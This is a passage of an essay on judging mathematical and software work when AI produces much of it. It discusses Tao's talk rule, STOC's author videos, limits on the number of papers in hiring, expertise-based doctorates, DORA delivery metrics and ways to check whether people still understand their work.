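Tao suggests a stricter rule of thumb. Authors should publish a result only if they convincingly show that they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper attribution. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has checked it.

A talk is better evidence of understanding than a paper because the audience can interrupt to ask why the steps come in that order, what goes wrong without one of the assumptions, or whether the method would work for a similar problem. These questions test much the same abilities that Avigad counts as understanding a proof.

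A rule that researchers must understand a result before publishing it would delay some useful results, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could yet fully explain. The delay would do little harm if "publish" means acceptance by a journal, since anyone could still download the code. It would do much more harm if researchers withheld a verified attack on an encryption scheme until they understood it. The rule therefore works better as a condition for academic credit than for releasing information.

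An author could have a model write her talk and predict the questions, but to answer them in front of experts she would still have to learn a good deal about the proof, which is part of the rule's purpose. She could get around the rule more easily by arranging a friendly audience, so an editor who adopted it should choose who asks the questions.

### STOC's experiment with videos

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where most papers prove theorems. In 2027 it is trying something close to Tao's rule. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the problem as papers whose authors don't understand the result, the area or the reasons for studying it. Such authors can't answer questions, which makes a conference much less useful for learning about new work.

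The programme committee limited each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use language models. The committee calls the rules experiments and plans to keep the ones that work.

According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. AI can help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A paper without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn.

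STOC's public list of submissions showed 1,665 papers, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. That count, taken before any withdrawals for missing videos, was slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. The limit of five papers per author didn't stop submissions from roughly doubling, though there might have been even more without it. Such a limit restrains only the most prolific authors, so it would have no effect if 1,600 people each submitted one paper.

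Reviewers also need time to watch the videos. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos last about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members if one person watches each video. If three people watch each one, each member spends 21 hours on videos, in addition to reading the papers.

A recording also can't show whether an author can answer questions, which was one of the committee's main worries, because the author could be reading a script that a model wrote. Recordings may also disadvantage poor speakers and people who are less fluent in English, although reviewers are supposed to ignore production quality, and STOC's call for papers lets authors request exceptions. Short live interviews might work better. If the committee held a 15-minute interview for each of 300 papers that it was seriously considering, the interviews would take 75 hours. They wouldn't reduce the number of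 submissions, but they would test whether authors can answer questions about their work.

### Three papers and a blackboard

Hiring committees have a similar problem. Fortnow quotes an old joke that deans "can't read but they can count", and adds that computer scientists often count papers too. He endorses two hiring guidelines from a group of theory faculty. Committees should consider any number of works from before July 2026, but at most three from then onwards, which the candidate chooses. They should also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example in a blackboard talk.

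Huiberts, who criticised OpenAI's manuscripts, thinks European institutions have already solved much of this problem. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, she describes committees that ask every applicant for three papers and judge those instead of the length of the publication list. German and Dutch funding agencies also consider only a few publications. When a colleague on a committee starts counting papers, Huiberts reminds them that the institution has signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which opposes such counts, and they usually stop.

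Under this system, an ambitious researcher has no reason to write a mediocre fourth paper. But only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for used this format, so a young mathematician can't yet safely ignore the employers that don't. A candidate could also submit the three most famous theorems that a model proved for her, which is why the second guideline matters more than the first. Interviewing five finalists for an extra two hours each would take one interviewer ten hours, or two interviewers twenty hours in total, which is little time for a decision that may last 30 years. Even so, a committee can learn little from three papers and a blackboard talk about whether someone referees carefully or teaches well.

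Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026) to judge a person's contribution to a paper by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. Credit would go to what remains, such as choosing the problem, finding a decisive reformulation or creating a concept.

This would remove the reward for running a model on a list of open problems. But each new model would reduce the work that earns credit, so a lemma that counted in March might not count in September, and committees would have to keep retesting old papers with the latest tools. Authors would also have a reason to hide how much a model had helped. And because the score measures the author's originality, it wouldn't show whether she understood the rest of the paper.

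In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026), a mathematician at the University of Toronto, warns against rewarding people for whatever AI currently does badly, such as building theories or asking good questions. Models improve faster than universities change their rules, so a department could spend years designing a test that is obsolete by the time it is used. He would plan for machines that surpass people at nearly all of mathematics, and adjust later if they don't.

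### A doctorate for expertise

Litt's goals are to produce and understand good mathematics and to produce good mathematicians. He thinks the profession mainly assesses these goals by asking people to prove theorems, and that this measure was always incomplete. A computer could list every consequence of the usual axioms, but most of them would interest no one.

He proposes awarding doctorates mainly for demonstrated expertise, even if AI produced the results in the thesis. As Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour summarise the plan, students would still learn under supervision and would have to show their understanding in a rigorous defence.

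If universities accepted theses that explain known results, thesis problems would be easier to find, because a student could work on a theorem that a model had already proved. The change would also reward someone who spends three years making sense of a long machine proof, which the current system hardly does. A thesis would no longer show that the student had once discovered something. That may be acceptable for a student who wants to explain or teach mathematics, but one who hopes to do original research also needs practice at being stuck on a problem whose answer she can't look up.

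Departments already have a reason to pass weak students, because a failed defence reflects badly on the supervisor. Outside examiners could reduce the problem by choosing an unfamiliar variation on the theorem and asking the student to work on it for a day. Even if she didn't solve it, the examiners would learn much more from her attempt than from a rehearsed presentation.

### Waiting to see what lasts

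Mathematicians could also judge results by whether other people use them and whether they enter textbooks. This measures what Tao calls canonicalisation, the stage he considers most valuable, and it is hard to fake because many independent people have to find the idea useful. However, it is too slow for hiring committees, which can't wait 20 years to see whether a postdoc's theorem reaches the textbooks.

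Citation counts are quick to collect, but they are much less informative than checking whether researchers with no connection to the authors have adapted a paper's method to a different problem and can say which idea they used. The Jacobian counterexample had tens of sequels within a week, so a paper can now collect citations before anyone has learned much from it. Checking for adaptations requires a person to read the later papers, so it suits prizes better than annual reviews.

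Textbooks can also credit the wrong person. A measure based on them would give Abel too little credit for his discovery about equations of degree five, since mathematicians now learn Galois's explanation instead. But it would correctly identify which version was more useful to later mathematicians.

### Measuring software delivery

For software, counts of lines of code and tickets have obvious faults. A count of tokens is worse because tokens cost money, so an employer who ranks programmers by how many they use is rewarding them for spending. A better starting point is the set of five measures that DORA, a research programme at Google, used in 2025 to describe how quickly and reliably teams deliver changes. The last column gives ways a team could improve each figure without helping its users.

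| Measure | What it records | How a team could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from saving a change to the shared code until it runs in the live program | Hold back code until it is nearly ready to release |
| Deployment frequency | How often the team puts changes into the live program | Release trivial changes |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a release that fails and needs immediate attention | Start the clock late |
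| Change fail rate | Share of releases that need immediate attention afterwards | Add many trivial, safe releases |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned and respond to a problem in the live program | Label urgent repairs as planned |

A single measure is easier to game than several used together. Suppose the hospital's programmers make 20 releases a month and four releases fail. If they add 20 trivial releases that all succeed, their failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, although the nurses still experience four failures. The hospital would notice that the nurses were no better off if it also tracked the number of failures and how long each one lasted.

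Measuring speed and reliability together is especially important when a team adopts AI. In DORA's 2025 survey, respondents who used more AI tended to report faster but less stable delivery, a pattern that a manager who looked only at speed would miss. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show that AI caused either the speed or the instability.

These measures are still about delivery. A team could score perfectly on all five while releasing features nobody wanted, and the 2026 productivity studies found much more code but little sign of extra use of the software. To find out whether users benefit, somebody has to ask what those users were trying to do. If the hospital wants trainees to work alongside supervisors, it can record how many trainee shifts had a supervisor present.

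With a little more effort, the hospital could make a fair comparison by choosing ten of its 20 wards at random to get the new feature a month early, then comparing supervision on the two groups. This would delay the benefit for the other ten wards. Managers could improve the figures by listing a supervisor who was really working on another floor, so the hospital should check some shifts against who was there. For a consumer app, the equivalent measure might be whether people managed to pay a bill or find a train, which is more useful than how many minutes they spent in the app.

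### Can the team change it next year?

A team can estimate how easy its program will be to change next year by tracking how long similar changes take and how often they break other parts of the program. If adding a rule about work shifts took two days last spring and adding a similar one takes five now, the program has probably become harder to change.

But better agents could make changes faster while the programmers understood less, so this measure can miss cognitive debt. A team could check for it directly by picking a recently merged change at random once a month and asking the programmer who approved it to explain why it works as it does and what else it affects. She would then make a small related change in a copy of the program. For software that people's lives or money depend on, she should sometimes do this without an agent, because the team may have to repair the program when the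 agent isn't working.

If six programmers each spent two hours a month on this, it would take 12 of their roughly 960 combined working hours, or just over 1%. The team could also borrow from Oertel and colleagues' experiment by planting a fault in the copy and timing how long it takes to find. A programmer could prepare by memorising an explanation the agent wrote, but random selection makes this harder, and an unfamiliar change would probably expose it.

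### A proof and a feature compared

Suppose a mathematician and her doctoral student use AI to prove an old conjecture about prime numbers, and the proof also settles 11 related questions. In the same week, a programmer uses AI to add the supervision rule to the hospital's scheduling program. Two years later, people assess both results using the two sets of measures.

| What people check | The proof | The feature |
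|---|---|---|
| Count | 12 open problems solved | 14 changes merged, 5 releases |
| Correctness and reliability | Lean accepts the proof, and experts have confirmed the statements | One release failed, and the team recovered in 20 minutes |
| Usefulness | 30 published theorems no longer need an assumption | Supervised trainee shifts rose from 70% to 96%, and ward managers save six hours a week |
| Explanation | The authors can explain the plan but not the main step | One programmer in five can explain how the rule affects holidays |
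| Later work | Many papers cite the result, but none has reused the method | A similar change now takes four days instead of two |
| Training | The student can't adapt the argument to an easier problem | A junior programmer can't find a planted fault |

Both look excellent in the first row and have similar weaknesses in the last three, but they call for different decisions. The managers save 312 hours a year. If the team makes six similar changes a year and each takes two extra days, it loses 12 working days, or 96 hours. The hospital still saves much more time than it loses and should keep the feature, though it would be sensible to spend some of the saved time teaching a second programmer how it works. One serious failure that nobody could repair might reverse this judgment.

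The proof is also useful because it strengthens 30 theorems. But under Tao's rule, a journal wouldn't have accepted it yet, and a department following Litt's plan shouldn't award the student a doctorate for it. It has also given number theorists hardly any new ideas so far. These shortcomings shouldn't matter to an engineer who only needs to know whether the conjecture is true.

It's better for a committee to keep the six rows separate and choose beforehand which ones matter for its decision. If it averaged them, the huge count in the first row could make up for the missing explanation in the fourth. Goodhart's law also applies to this table. If a university promoted people for the number of papers that reused their methods, some would soon arrange for friends to reuse those methods.

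### Evidence returns before training does

Most of these proposals test whether somebody already understands the work. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour warn that institutions tend to restore this kind of evidence, because evaluators notice immediately when it is missing, but neglect the practice that used to build the ability. After receiving a flood of AI-written article pitches, one newsroom began accepting pitches only by telephone. That helped the editors judge the reporters, but it did not replace whatever the reporters had learned by writing their pitches.

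Oral exams have the same limitation, since they can show that a student understands an argument without giving her practice in constructing and revising one. The blackboard talks and STOC's videos fit this pattern because reviewers and hiring committees introduced or proposed them to solve their own problems. They still have some value as training, because an author usually has to study a proof before she can explain it. But she may do so in the week before the deadline, after a model has done the part of the work that would have taught her most.

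Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour also expect institutions to redefine a practice by its visible output. They borrow an example from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who described how central heating replaced the hearth. A family used to chop wood, tend the fire and gather round it. Once radiators supplied the heat, all of this could look like an inefficient way to warm a room. Hospitals may make the same mistake with AI that writes doctors' notes. The notes may be accurate, but writing them used to force trainee doctors to combine scattered information and commit to an assessment.

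Even people who start out caring about the process can end up judging only the results. A journal that can't tell how much of a paper AI wrote may eventually judge only how new the results are. Its editors may then come to believe that it doesn't matter how anyone produced a paper, although at first they ignored the question only because they couldn't answer it. A software firm could reach the same position if it stopped checking whether programmers understood their changes because the checks took too long.

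To find out whether people are learning, a department or firm has to follow the same people over time, because a single test mostly shows how good they were when they arrived. It could give first-year doctoral students or new programmers an unfamiliar problem, then a comparable one a year later, to see how much they had improved. This approach is slow, and with ten students a year the results would be rough. People might also do badly on the first test on purpose, so it shouldn't affect anyone's pay or place on the course.

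Each field also has to train people, which even a good test of progress doesn't do. Students need time to work on problems without being given the answer, and junior programmers need time to study the code they merge. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour argue that people who would bear the less visible losses should have a real say in redesigning a practice. In these two fields, that means asking students and junior programmers, who have the most to lose and usually the least influence over hiring rules.

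### Do these standards protect insiders?

A sceptic could reply that nobody can measure understanding, so established experts will decide who has it and favour people like themselves. Some mathematicians share part of this suspicion. Litt worries that many of his colleagues' proposals, and some of his own earlier ones, try to preserve academic institutions and their role as gatekeepers instead of what mathematicians value. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, complains that the declaration's recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. Juhász, the Oxford mathematician, writes in *Proofs and Prompts* that many recent statements confuse fears about jobs and the status quo with the aim of research.

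Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to decide what should happen to their subject instead of asking what will. This is good advice against fatalism, but the mathematicians best placed to decide already sit on committees, which is what the sceptic worries about.

Some of the new rules favour established researchers. The hiring statement lets candidates submit any number of works from before July 2026, so someone who finished a doctorate in 2020 can submit far more than someone who started in 2025. STOC's reviewers can now see whether a paper comes from a famous professor. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lets most authors submit up to 20 papers in 2027, but allows only one from anyone who has never published at a major AI conference. That rule discourages newcomers from flooding reviewers with papers, but it is based on an author's publication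 history, not on whether she understands her work.

Understanding can be measured to some extent. Teachers assess it whenever they ask a student to apply a method to a problem she hasn't seen. Their judgments are imperfect, but a committee can check how reliable they are by having two groups of examiners question the same candidates separately. If the groups often disagree, the committee shouldn't use either group's verdict to make decisions about a candidate's career.

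Counting papers can also put outsiders at a disadvantage, including a student who can't afford $200 a month for the best AI model. Fortnow asks whether departments would end up rewarding access to the more expensive models. A live test could help the student if it let her show what she knew. It could also help Abramov, the programmer who used AI to prove Conway's conjecture, if he studied the proof well enough to explain it or found a specialist who could. The Leiden working group asks mathematicians to make their standards explicit so that newcomers can take part, and examiners could do this by publishing sample questions and recordings of successful talks.

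The same tests should apply to senior people. A professor who puts her name on a student's AI-assisted paper should be ready to answer questions about it, and so should the lead engineer who approves an agent's changes to the hospital's program. If a department published how often newcomers and established researchers passed, outsiders could see whether one group did much better and ask the examiners why.
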